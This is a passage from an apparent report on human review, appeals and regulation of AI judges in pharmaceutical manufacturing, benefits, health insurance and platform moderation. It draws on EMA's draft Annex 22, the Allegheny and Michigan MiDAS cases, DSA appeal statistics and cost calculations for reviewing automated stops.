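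The second objection is harder to answer. The factory could change one detail of a record at a time and see whether the verdict changes, but this would only show which details affect the verdict, not why. How much that matters depends on the weight regulators give to reasons when error rates are low.

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), an industry association, opposed the exclusion in its comments on the draft. It wants regulators to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical uses if the manufacturer evaluates them rigorously and gives a risk-based justification for using them. It objects to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, and points to existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. It also says the draft never defines "direct impact".

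Suppose the factory keeps all its existing tests and signatures and adds a language-model judge that can only place extra holds. A missed fault would be no more likely to reach a patient than before, so the factory could argue that the judge has no direct impact. That argument fails as soon as managers cut back the old tests because the judge seems to be working. A rule based on risk could treat these two situations differently, but inspectors would have to keep checking which one applied.

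ISPE also says that measures such as sensitivity don't apply to generated text. It suggests others, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a judge, because a verdict of "hold" or "pass" is a classification, whatever kind of model produced it, and a factory can count wrong stops and wrong passes. The case for allowing language models is therefore stronger for judges with measurable verdicts than for models that write batch records.

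ISPE argues that having people check every output may discourage companies from using machine learning at all. It prefers automated monitoring that sends only anomalies to experts. In Bhandari's case, though, each rating looked normal on its own, so the monitoring would have had to compare whole groups of ratings.

Drapeau proposes approving a combination of person, system, version and task. He bases this on a test that makers of sterile drugs use, in which staff run the whole process with a nutrient medium in place of the drug. Any contamination grows in the medium, and the room, equipment and staff pass or fail together. Under his proposal, reviewers would have to show that they can catch specific errors, such as an invented reference, and a new model version would require a reassessment. The idea is practical for advisory systems, but it assumes that a qualified person is involved when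 the decision is made, which is not the case for automatic decisions.

According to Drapeau, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 sets out seven steps for establishing whether a model is credible enough for a defined use, and contains no equivalent ban on one type of model.

### The EMA workshop and the final text

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an industry conference in April that the review of those comments was complete and that many respondents opposed banning particular technologies outright.

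Regulators are open to changing the rule. In an interview with Bioprocess Online, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group, said the drafting group has to decide whether to replace the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models with one based on a model's impact and on how far a manufacturer can reduce the risk.

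EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for expert presentations and a closed day for the drafting group. The questions on the workshop's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, are about guardrails, the controls that prevent or contain a model's errors. EMA asked how reliably guardrails catch invented data, what should happen when they fail, and how a manufacturer can keep them validated when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

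An AI judge can be such a guardrail. If a language model checks another language model's batch report, the factory has to validate both, and the judge raises the same problems as the model it checks. A fixed rule or a static classifier would be easier to justify under the current draft.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of three industry associations as leaders of all six topics on the open day. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, and its drafting group reviewed the contributions separately the next day. EMA said it expected a report from the workshop, but in August Drapeau still described it as forthcoming.

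In February, EMA expected to publish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting on data and AI give early 2027. Drapeau cites a work plan under which the inspectors would send their final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. On November 4, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft whose wording could change, so the exclusion of language models remained a proposal.

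## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Several of the safeguards described so far end with human review, and some critics of automatic decisions want a person to decide every case. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, a 2026 opinion piece on automated denials of public benefits, argues that a machine may recommend a decision but should never make one. This argument assumes that a person who examines the case and can change the outcome will usually notice when the machine is wrong.

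An inspector who reviews batches the judge has stopped can make two mistakes. She can confirm a wrong stop, in which case the review has cost money and changed nothing, or she can release a faulty batch and do harm that the judge had prevented.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output and examine the case less carefully because of it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow its advice despite contradictory evidence. Experts make both kinds, and the bias persists despite training or explicit instructions to verify the output. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches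 to be correct three times as often as they were.

People can also trust a machine too little, especially after seeing it make mistakes, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that research on automation bias mostly concerns questions whose answers a person could check, such as a medical diagnosis, while research on aversion mostly concerns forecasts, such as who will be rearrested. They also cite evidence that people defer more under time pressure and on complex tasks, and less when they have to answer for the decision.

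Three out of four of the factory judge's stops are wrong, and an inspector who notices this may start releasing held batches out of habit. That mistake is more expensive than deferring to the judge too much, which might be the expected error because someone could check whether a stop was right.

It probably also matters whether the reviewer sees the verdict before the evidence. Suppose the AI judge holds a batch for chipped edges. The inspector finds the edges sound and releases the batch without looking at the humidity readings, which she might have read first if nobody had told her about the edges. She has overruled the verdict, but it still influenced what she checked. Green cites experiments with simulated court cases in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, than those who did not.

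Other errors are hard to catch because they are rare, and few people stay alert through the long gaps between them. Only about one in 1,900 batches that the factory's judge passes is faulty, so someone who double-checked twenty passed batches a day would come across a faulty one about once in 96 working days.

### Child-welfare screeners with wrong scores

The best field evidence in favor of human review comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that condensed hundreds of administrative data items into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool also displayed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

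The county later found that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, partly because database queries had returned zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

| What the worker saw | Share of reports investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, lower than it should have been | almost 60% |
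| Score of 11 to 15, correct or higher than it should have been | about 30% |
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |

The workers were good at noticing when the tool had underestimated the risk. Reports that deserved the mandatory label were investigated about equally often, whatever score the tool displayed. The visits that followed suggest the workers were right. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those with an underestimated score and in 15% of the others.

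The workers were much worse at noticing overestimates. Among cases below the highest scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They also went along with 57% of the mistaken mandatory labels, only nine percentage points below the rate for all mandatory labels. They therefore rejected many labels without distinguishing sharply between correct and mistaken ones. In the terms used for AI judges, they caught wrong passes better than wrong stops, though operators usually add reviewers to catch wrong stops.

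This wasn't an experiment, and the recalculated score is still the tool's own estimate, which can be wrong about a child. Some recalculated scores also differ because the records changed later, for example when someone else was identified as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to such a change, the workers would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the faulty queries.

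### What reviewers know that the machine doesn't

Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but considers it an exception. He reads most of the evidence as showing that people judge algorithmic output badly and override it in the wrong cases. American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green concludes that people mostly lack the ability to provide the oversight that rules require of them, and that the assurance of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems.

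The disagreement is partly about the information and experience a reviewer has. The Allegheny workers had information from the call and could open the administrative records to see the family history that the tool had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe these conditions contributed to the result, though their data can't show how much. They wonder whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. A reviewer who sees only the judge's record and verdict has none of these advantages.

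Two large reviews of experiments suggest what happens on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experimental studies. The combination of a person and an AI system did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It gained over the better one where the person was stronger, and lost where the AI was. Most of those systems were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 papers:

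| Combination compared with | 2024 | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, +0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, and −0.35 means the average human-AI combination does better than only about 36% of results from the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

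The second row is the relevant one for an operator. If the judge is more accurate than the reviewer on the same material, letting the reviewer overrule it will tend to make the verdicts worse. But the average covers many kinds of work besides checking verdicts, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis reported how the AI performed alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

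The 2026 analysis found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This suggests that an inspector who opens the box will help more than one who rereads the record. The analysis also found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, whereas Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations. Both findings can be true, because an explanation that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their average performance if the AI is usually right, and still leave them worse at catching its mistakes. The 2026 result is also a correlation across different experiments, so the explanations may not have caused the gain.

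### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. A federal court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had written, rather than learning from data. MiDAS therefore can't show how accurate AI judges are, but it is a rare case in which the same system produced findings both with and without staff involvement.

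When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a person's claim and an employer's wage report, it sent the person a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the rules counted it as fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also counted as fraud, even if the person stated that the error was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. The system then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpaid amount. If the person didn't pay, it began intercepting tax refunds, and wage garnishment could follow.

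Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed all the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts give a higher error rate for the automatic findings. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) and The Contrarian both put it at 93%, which The Contrarian attributes to an audit. That figure came from a first state review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state had by then reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found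 no fraud in 20,965 of them. The 93% figure is correct for the reviewed cases, but 85% is the better figure for the automatic findings as a whole.

The records don't show that investigators cut the error rate from 85% to 44%, because nobody assigned cases to them at random, and the ones they received may have been stronger to begin with. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency described the staff-involved cases as ones in which staff had later taken part and contacted the claimant. But according to the court, staff could also reach a fraud finding by applying the same logic trees, which required one whenever a claimant hadn't answered the questionnaire. Even staff who applied that rule carefully would make the same error as the computer.

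Sometimes it isn't even clear whether a person made the decision. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But in her file, the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, appeared beside each of the final stages, and these followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A reversal also doesn't always mean that the person was entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't due but had not intended fraud. An interim report on the staff-involved cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of reversals to the agency's practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, which could make someone who worked for only part of it appear to have earned money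 in weeks of unemployment. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Another 15% resulted from information that the agency obtained only when it reached the claimant, so a reviewer with just the file would not have had it.

Staff eventually told the agency's director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015, according to the court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. This was almost two years after the system's launch. Stephen Geskey, who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". People who work with an AI judge every day may be better at noticing that it is wrong too often than at correcting individual verdicts, but then they need a way to reach someone who can switch it off.

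### What reviewing 392 stops is worth

Whether review saves money depends on both of the reviewer's error rates. In the example of 10,000 batches, the judge stopped 297 sound batches and 95 faulty ones. At €20,000 for a wrong stop and €1,000,000 for a wrong pass, its errors cost €10.9 million.

Suppose that a reviewer examines each stop for €500. Let q be the share of wrong stops she clears, and r the share of faulty batches she releases by mistake. Review saves money if

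392 × €500 + r × 95 × €1,000,000 < q × 297 × €20,000

If she clears 90% of the wrong stops, she saves the factory €5.35 million. Subtracting the €196,000 cost of the reviews leaves €5.15 million to cover her mistakes. Releasing all 95 faulty batches would cost €95 million, so the factory is better off with her only if r, the share she releases, is below 5.4%, or about five batches.

| What happens to the 392 stops | Sound batches still stopped | Faulty batches released | Total cost |
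|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 297 | 0 | €10.9 million |
| Reviewer clears 90% of wrong stops, releases 2% of faulty batches | 30 | 1.9 | €7.7 million |
| Reviewer clears 90% of wrong stops, releases 10% of faulty batches | 30 | 9.5 | €15.3 million |
| As in the previous row, but a second reviewer must agree to each release | 56 | 1 | €7.4 million |
| Reliable laboratory test at €2,000 | 0 | 0 | €5.8 million |

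Every total includes €5 million for the faulty batches that the judge passed, which a review of stops can't reach.

A reviewer who catches nine out of ten faulty batches would cost the factory €4.4 million more than no review. Requiring a second signature fixes this if the second reviewer is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes. If he signs whatever his colleague has signed, the factory pays for two reviews and gets the result of one. The laboratory test from the previous section costs four times as much per batch but is still the cheapest option overall. It would work out cheaper than the €500 review even if the reviewer never released a faulty batch, because she would still leave 30 sound batches on hold.

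Whether review helps depends on how much harm each kind of error does. As a rough illustration, reviewers who behaved like the Allegheny workers would reject 43% of the wrong stops and 34% of the right ones. (The second figure is the rejection rate for all mandatory labels, so it is probably too high for the right stops, and not every rejection was a mistake.) In the factory, these reviewers would raise the total cost to about €41 million. On a platform that considers a wrongful suspension as bad as a missed violation, they would cut errors from 302 to about 207. Even mediocre review can be worthwhile where most stops are wrong and a wrong release does limited harm.

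### Making the review real

The reviewer needs enough time to reach a different conclusion. The log should record how long each review took, since a confirmation after twenty seconds gives little information about the batch. She also needs evidence from outside the judge's record. In a case like Michigan's, that would be an answer from the claimant. If she notes her own view before the software shows the verdict, the factory can measure how often the verdict changes her mind.

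The reviewer also needs the authority to disagree. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, observes that the record of an approval doesn't show whether approving was the reviewer's only practical choice. A consulting firm had advised Michigan to have examiners review MiDAS's recommendations, but to require a manager's approval whenever an examiner disagreed. Such a rule makes it easier to agree, although the Allegheny workers rejected a third of mandatory labels under a similar one. The factory has a reason to require the extra signature for releases, because a wrong release costs fifty times as much as a wrong stop. A platform that mainly fears wrongful suspensions should require it when a reviewer confirms a suspension.

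Operators often count overrides to check whether reviewers are paying attention. A very low count would be a bad sign here. If 76% of the judge's stops are wrong and the inspector releases only 5% of the stopped batches, she is upholding most of the wrong stops. But even an override rate of 76% wouldn't show that she is releasing the right batches. An inspector who released 76% of them at random would have the same rate and let out about 72 of the 95 faulty batches.

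To tell good overrides from bad ones, the factory can mix in cases whose answers it knows, without telling the reviewers which they are. It needs to plant sound batches as well as faulty ones, and the software must prevent a planted faulty batch from shipping. If reviewers catch 54 planted faulty batches in a row, the factory can be 95% confident that they release fewer than 5.4% of faulty batches. At one planted faulty batch a week, this takes just over a year. Planted cases also make faults less rare, which may help keep reviewers alert, but they test only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

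### The cost in speed

The usual objection to human review is that it removes the speed that led the operator to adopt the judge. This is true of full review, which would also be poor value in the factory. Checking the 9,608 passed batches at €500 each would cost €4.8 million, and the five faulty ones among them cost €5 million. To break even, the reviewers would have to find at least 96% of the faults, which occur about once in 1,900 batches, and never stop a sound batch.

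Reviewing only the holds takes much less work than reviewing every verdict. The factory's judge holds about four batches a day, and the other 96 move on without waiting for a reviewer. Holds still take effect immediately, so review doesn't delay the verdicts that protect patients.

At a larger scale, even this can become unaffordable. A platform that judged a million items a day and stopped the same share would have 39,200 stops to review. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 820 people full-time. Spending thirty seconds would reduce that to about 41, but they could do little more than read the verdict and agree. It would be better for the platform to review suspensions properly and leave minor blocks to random checks. When a chatbot's answer is blocked, the user has usually left before a reviewer could open the case.

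## What appeals correct and what they miss

A platform that can't review every stop by its AI judge can review only those that somebody appeals. Reviewers then spend their time only on cases where someone thinks the judge was wrong, and that person often has information the judge never saw. But wrong decisions that nobody appeals stay in place.

### From the notice to the restored account

Suppose that a marketplace's AI judge suspends a seller for offering counterfeit watches. The watches are genuine, and she has the wholesaler's invoices.

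To appeal a decision, a person first needs notice of it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law for online platforms, requires platforms to tell users about a restriction, give reasons, and disclose whether software made the decision. They must also tell users that they can challenge it through the platform's own complaint system, a certified out-of-court body or the courts. A notice can meet a formal requirement and still be useless. The Contrarian criticizes US benefit notices that give the reason as a code nobody can contest. In Germany, the national regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA violations in 2025, and inadequate reasons for account suspensions were among the main subjects, according to heise online's *DSA Report*.

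Giving a seller reasons is especially hard with a decision model, because it outputs only a score, such as 0.94, which she can't rebut. The marketplace could run the judge on each rule separately, then tell her which rule triggered the suspension and which listing broke it. She would then know which invoices to send, though not how the judge reached its verdict.

A generative judge does write reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced the verdict. When Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyze human-rights cases, the model did much of its reasoning in a hidden stage. OpenAI returns at most a short summary of that stage, and with the plainest prompt the summary was empty in half the cases. Law students rated the analyses more thorough when the model was given an expert's prompt (4.45 out of 5, against 3.95 with the plainest prompt), yet the model got one more case right with the plainest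 prompt. If a seller refutes the stated reason, the judge may therefore still react to something else in her listing.

Next she needs a way to submit the invoices. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or send supporting evidence. In November 2026, the Commission made commitments from Meta binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers the changes superficial and says they leave problems such as unjustified account suspensions unsolved. The text box still matters because, without new evidence, a second decision-maker sees the same record as the first.

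An appeal requires someone to decide the case again, and soon. A question to the Commission in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* cites a report that proceedings often remained undecided after 90 or even 180 days.

Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the content or benefit will be restored. Out-of-court decisions under the DSA don't bind the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports how often platforms handled content as User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had recommended in 2025. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Some of the report's authors work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software. Restoration can also come too late. According to The Contrarian, Indiana's automated system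 cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she had missed an appointment while in the hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. In cases like hers, benefits should continue until someone has heard the appeal.

Finally, the operator has to correct whatever caused the error. If the operator only restores the seller's account, the judge may suspend her again when it next evaluates the same listing.

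### May an AI judge hear the appeal?

The DSA allows platforms to remove posts and suspend accounts automatically, but it has stricter rules for complaints. Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not "solely on the basis of automated ...". The explanatory text in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 58* also calls for human review where a complaint system uses automation.

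The wording doesn't make clear how much a person must do. It could mean that someone must decide every complaint, or, more loosely, that qualified staff must supervise a system that prepares most of the decisions and step in where needed. Large platforms have reason to prefer the looser reading, since they decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and spending five minutes on each would occupy about 4,200 people full-time. The parliamentary question also covered how the Commission enforces the ban on solely automated complaint decisions. MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026) summarizes a written answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who pointed to monitoring and to current proceedings against Meta and X.

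Appeals move faster when an AI handles the first stage. A model can read an invoice in seconds, so a seller with an obvious case gets her shop back the same day. This also leaves human reviewers more time for difficult complaints. But a second model tends to share the first one's mistakes. Using the same model is worse, because it would usually repeat its verdict on an unchanged record.

One compromise lets the model grant appeals but never reject them. Suppose that 1,000 suspended sellers appeal, and 400 of them are innocent. The model restores 240 of the innocent sellers and, by mistake, 30 of the guilty ones. People decide the other 730 cases. The reviewers' workload falls by 27%, and a person still reviews the cases of the 160 innocent sellers the model failed to recognize. If the model could also reject appeals, those 160 would lose without human review.

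This arrangement suits cases where wrongly restoring an account does limited harm, so it would be a poor choice for accounts suspended over fraud. It also needs some human supervision to be lawful in the EU, because Article 20(6) covers decisions in the user's favor as well. Staff would at least have to check a sample of the restored accounts.

### How much an appeal can correct

The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is

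share corrected = chance that a wrongly treated party appeals × chance that the appeal succeeds

If 10% of wrongly suspended users appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, appeals correct 8% of the wrongful suspensions. On a platform whose judge wrongly suspends 297 accounts, appeals would restore about 24 and leave about 273 suspended.

Perfect appeal decisions would raise the number of restored accounts only to about 30, while doubling the share of people who appeal would raise it to about 48. When few people appeal, an operator will usually correct more errors by making it easier to appeal than by improving the appeal decisions.

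A fee has the opposite effect, but it may have other benefits. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, trace the DSA's out-of-court system to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec. In the experiment, a user paid a noticeable fee to bring a dispute. If the user won, the platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body, so an appeal cost the platform money only when it had been wrong. Platforms made more accurate decisions under this arrangement.

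Under the law as passed, unlike in the experiment, the dispute bodies' decisions don't bind platforms, and all eleven certified bodies are free for users, with the platform paying whether it wins or loses. Users can choose among the bodies, so charging a fee puts a body at a disadvantage. Hungary's charged about €10 until March 2026, then dropped the fee. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They call for a study but offer no measurement of a decline in quality, and they work with a partnership of the platforms that pay for the disputes. Their point about incentives is still sound. A platform that pays the same whether a suspension was right or wrong can still save money by having fewer disputes, but that gives it a weaker reason to be accurate.

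The threat of a penalty can also deter people from appealing. Under the DSA, platforms can suspend users who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. Some of these users were surely abusing the system. But the platform that made the original decision also decides which complaints are unfounded, and if it gets that wrong, users can lose the ability to appeal.

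### A reversal rate is not an error rate

The share of complaints that platforms reverse can be very far from their error rate, although Maynard treats it as the nearest thing the Digital Services Act offers to a self-graded error rate. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 100 people appeal, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes reverses 80 of the refusals. The reversal rate is 80%. At least 80 refusals were wrong and at least 20 were right, but nobody has examined the other 900, so the error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

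People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate across all refusals. If the insurer checked a random 100 of the 900 unchallenged refusals and found 30 wrong, it would estimate that 270 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 80 reversed on appeal gives 350 wrong refusals, or 35% of the total. Appeals would have corrected less than a quarter of them.

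US health insurance provides real figures of this kind. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people who qualify for Medicare, the federal program mainly for older people, and almost all require advance approval for some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial refusals that year. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but AI did not make all of these refusals, and the data don't show which ones it influenced. KFF also gives figures for traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services.

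| Refusals | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Refusals of medical equipment look much worse than refusals of ambulance transport when judged by reversal rate. But as a share of all refusals, reversals were five times as common for ambulances, because people appealed those refusals much more often. Neither figure shows which kind of refusal was wrong more often.

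The same reasoning as in the insurer example puts the share of wrong refusals across Medicare Advantage between 9% and 98%. Even the lower figure assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake. KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked a required document. The insurer may then have been right to refuse on the record it had, but the patient still waited for necessary care.

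Platform figures have the same problem. According to European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the law's first two years, and platforms reversed 30%. For the second half of 2025 Maynard finds 39.1%, with enormous variation:

| Platform | Complaints decided, second half of 2025 | Reversed |
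|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

SHEIN's AI judge could be far less accurate than YouTube's, or SHEIN could be quicker to reverse a decision when a seller complains. YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its decisions are accurate or that its reviewers are reluctant to overturn them. The platforms report these numbers themselves, and the totals combine automated and human decisions. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose their outcomes.

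Outside bodies reach a different result. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, overturned about 75% of the decisions it reviewed between April and September 2026, according to Anews' *Social media platforms fail to remove reported scams, EU report finds* (2026). It overturned 93% of YouTube's, though by YouTube's own account it is right about nine times out of ten. These overturn rates don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because very few cases reach an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes across all the large platforms in half a year, about one for every 3,000 complaints they decided.

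Out-of-court bodies also reverse many decisions without assessing the content. In 2025, User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Eder and colleagues report that in cases where a platform should have supplied the content it had restricted, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and the user won nearly all of those. Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 7,000 default decisions because it couldn't review the content. In the 3,000 cases where it could, it sided with the user 59% of the time.

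### An essay that scored zero

In 2025, a computer system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 student essays in Massachusetts state tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, includes confirmation from the state's education department. In mid-July, a Lowell elementary school teacher noticed that the scores did not fit her student's work. A district official rescored three essays. One score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third went from zero to six out of seven. The teacher could act in time because the state sends districts preliminary results and gives them a period to report problems. The testing contractor then rescored the affected essays.

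The department blamed a temporary technical issue, so the case doesn't show that the scoring model misjudges writing. One of the published figures also looks doubtful. The department said the issue affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

Human scorers had supposedly been checking 10% of the essays. If that check was random and took place after the fault, they would have seen about 140 of the wrong scores among some 75,000 checked essays. Errors that rare are easy to miss among the ordinary differences between two markers. A teacher who knows the student notices a zero at once. A zero would also stand out in grade 10, where every essay gets both a computer score and a human one, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025).

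The case also shows that an appeal can correct errors beyond the verdicts being appealed. One teacher's complaint led to the correction of about 1,400 scores because the contractor looked for the cause. If it had only rescored the three essays, the other scores would have stayed wrong unless someone else complained.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Hardly anyone appeals when a judge passes something it should have rejected. A patient who takes a faulty tablet doesn't know that a judge evaluated it, and a supplier whose faulty powder passed has no reason to complain. The DSA partly addresses this by letting people who report content challenge a platform's decision to leave it up. Appeals Centre Europe found that platforms had left fraudulent posts online in breach of their own rules even after users reported them. But people can only report scams they recognize, and the most damaging scams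 are probably the ones they don't recognize in time.

Wrong stops can also go unchallenged when nobody would miss the item. Kim and Han's press rejects some sound tablets, and nobody contests those rejections. A production manager might contest a hold on a whole batch, though perhaps not if a replacement is ready to ship. A chatbot user whose answer disappears usually asks again or leaves.

Some people who have lost something don't appeal, perhaps because they are too ill or don't know that they can. Others appeal but never get a decision on the substance. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible in 2025, about half of them because the dispute fell outside the law's scope. Hungary's dispute body turned away people whose accounts had been suspended after a hack, because it could not identify a separate decision to challenge.

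An operator can't treat a lack of appeals as evidence that its judge is accurate, and still needs random checks of both the items the judge stopped and the items it passed.

### Using appeals to correct the judge

Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use dispute outcomes to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems. The operator should first find out why each appeal succeeded, because changing the threshold is often the wrong fix.

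| Why the appeal succeeded | What needs correcting |
|---|---|
| The judge misread the evidence it had | The judge, its criteria or its threshold |
| The user supplied a missing document | The record that the judge receives |
| The rule was unclear or too broad | The criteria |
| The platform never sent the content to the dispute body | The platform's own procedure |

Even the reversals that reflect the judge's mistakes come from an unrepresentative group. In the next example, a platform has suspended 10,000 accounts, and every justified appeal succeeds.

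| | Business accounts | Private accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly suspended | 200 (10%) | 1,600 (20%) |
| Wrongly suspended users who appeal | 50% | 5% |
| Suspensions reversed | 100 | 80 |
| Reversals as a share of suspensions | 5% | 1% |

The AI judge wrongly suspends private users twice as often as businesses, but reversals on appeal make its error rate look five times higher for businesses. A platform that relied on reversals would make the judge more lenient toward businesses and leave most of the wrongful suspensions in place. It could correct for this by dividing each group's reversals by its appeal rate, so that 80 reversals at a 5% appeal rate would indicate 1,600 wrongful suspensions. But this requires the appeal rate among wrongly suspended users, which the platform can learn only by checking a random sample of suspensions.

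Appeals alone may not show whether the suspension threshold is right. Suppose that the judge suspended 1,000 accounts with scores between 0.90 and 0.92, and that 60 users appealed and 45 won. Those results fit any share of wrongful suspensions from 4.5% to 98.5%. If the platform wants to suspend only when a violation is at least 50% likely, the appeals can't show whether these suspensions meet that standard. If a random check of 100 of them found 62 wrongful suspensions, the platform should raise its threshold to 0.92. Appeals still help decide where to look first, since a run of reversals in one score range or product category is an early warning that takes little effort to spot.

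Appeals by suspended users also can reveal only wrongful suspensions. Violations that the judge missed produce few complaints or none, so a platform that adjusted its threshold after every batch of reversals would make its judge steadily more lenient. Before each change, the platform should test the new threshold on a random sample of accounts, including ones the judge had passed, and count the violations that would get through.

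## When the law requires a human, and who is liable

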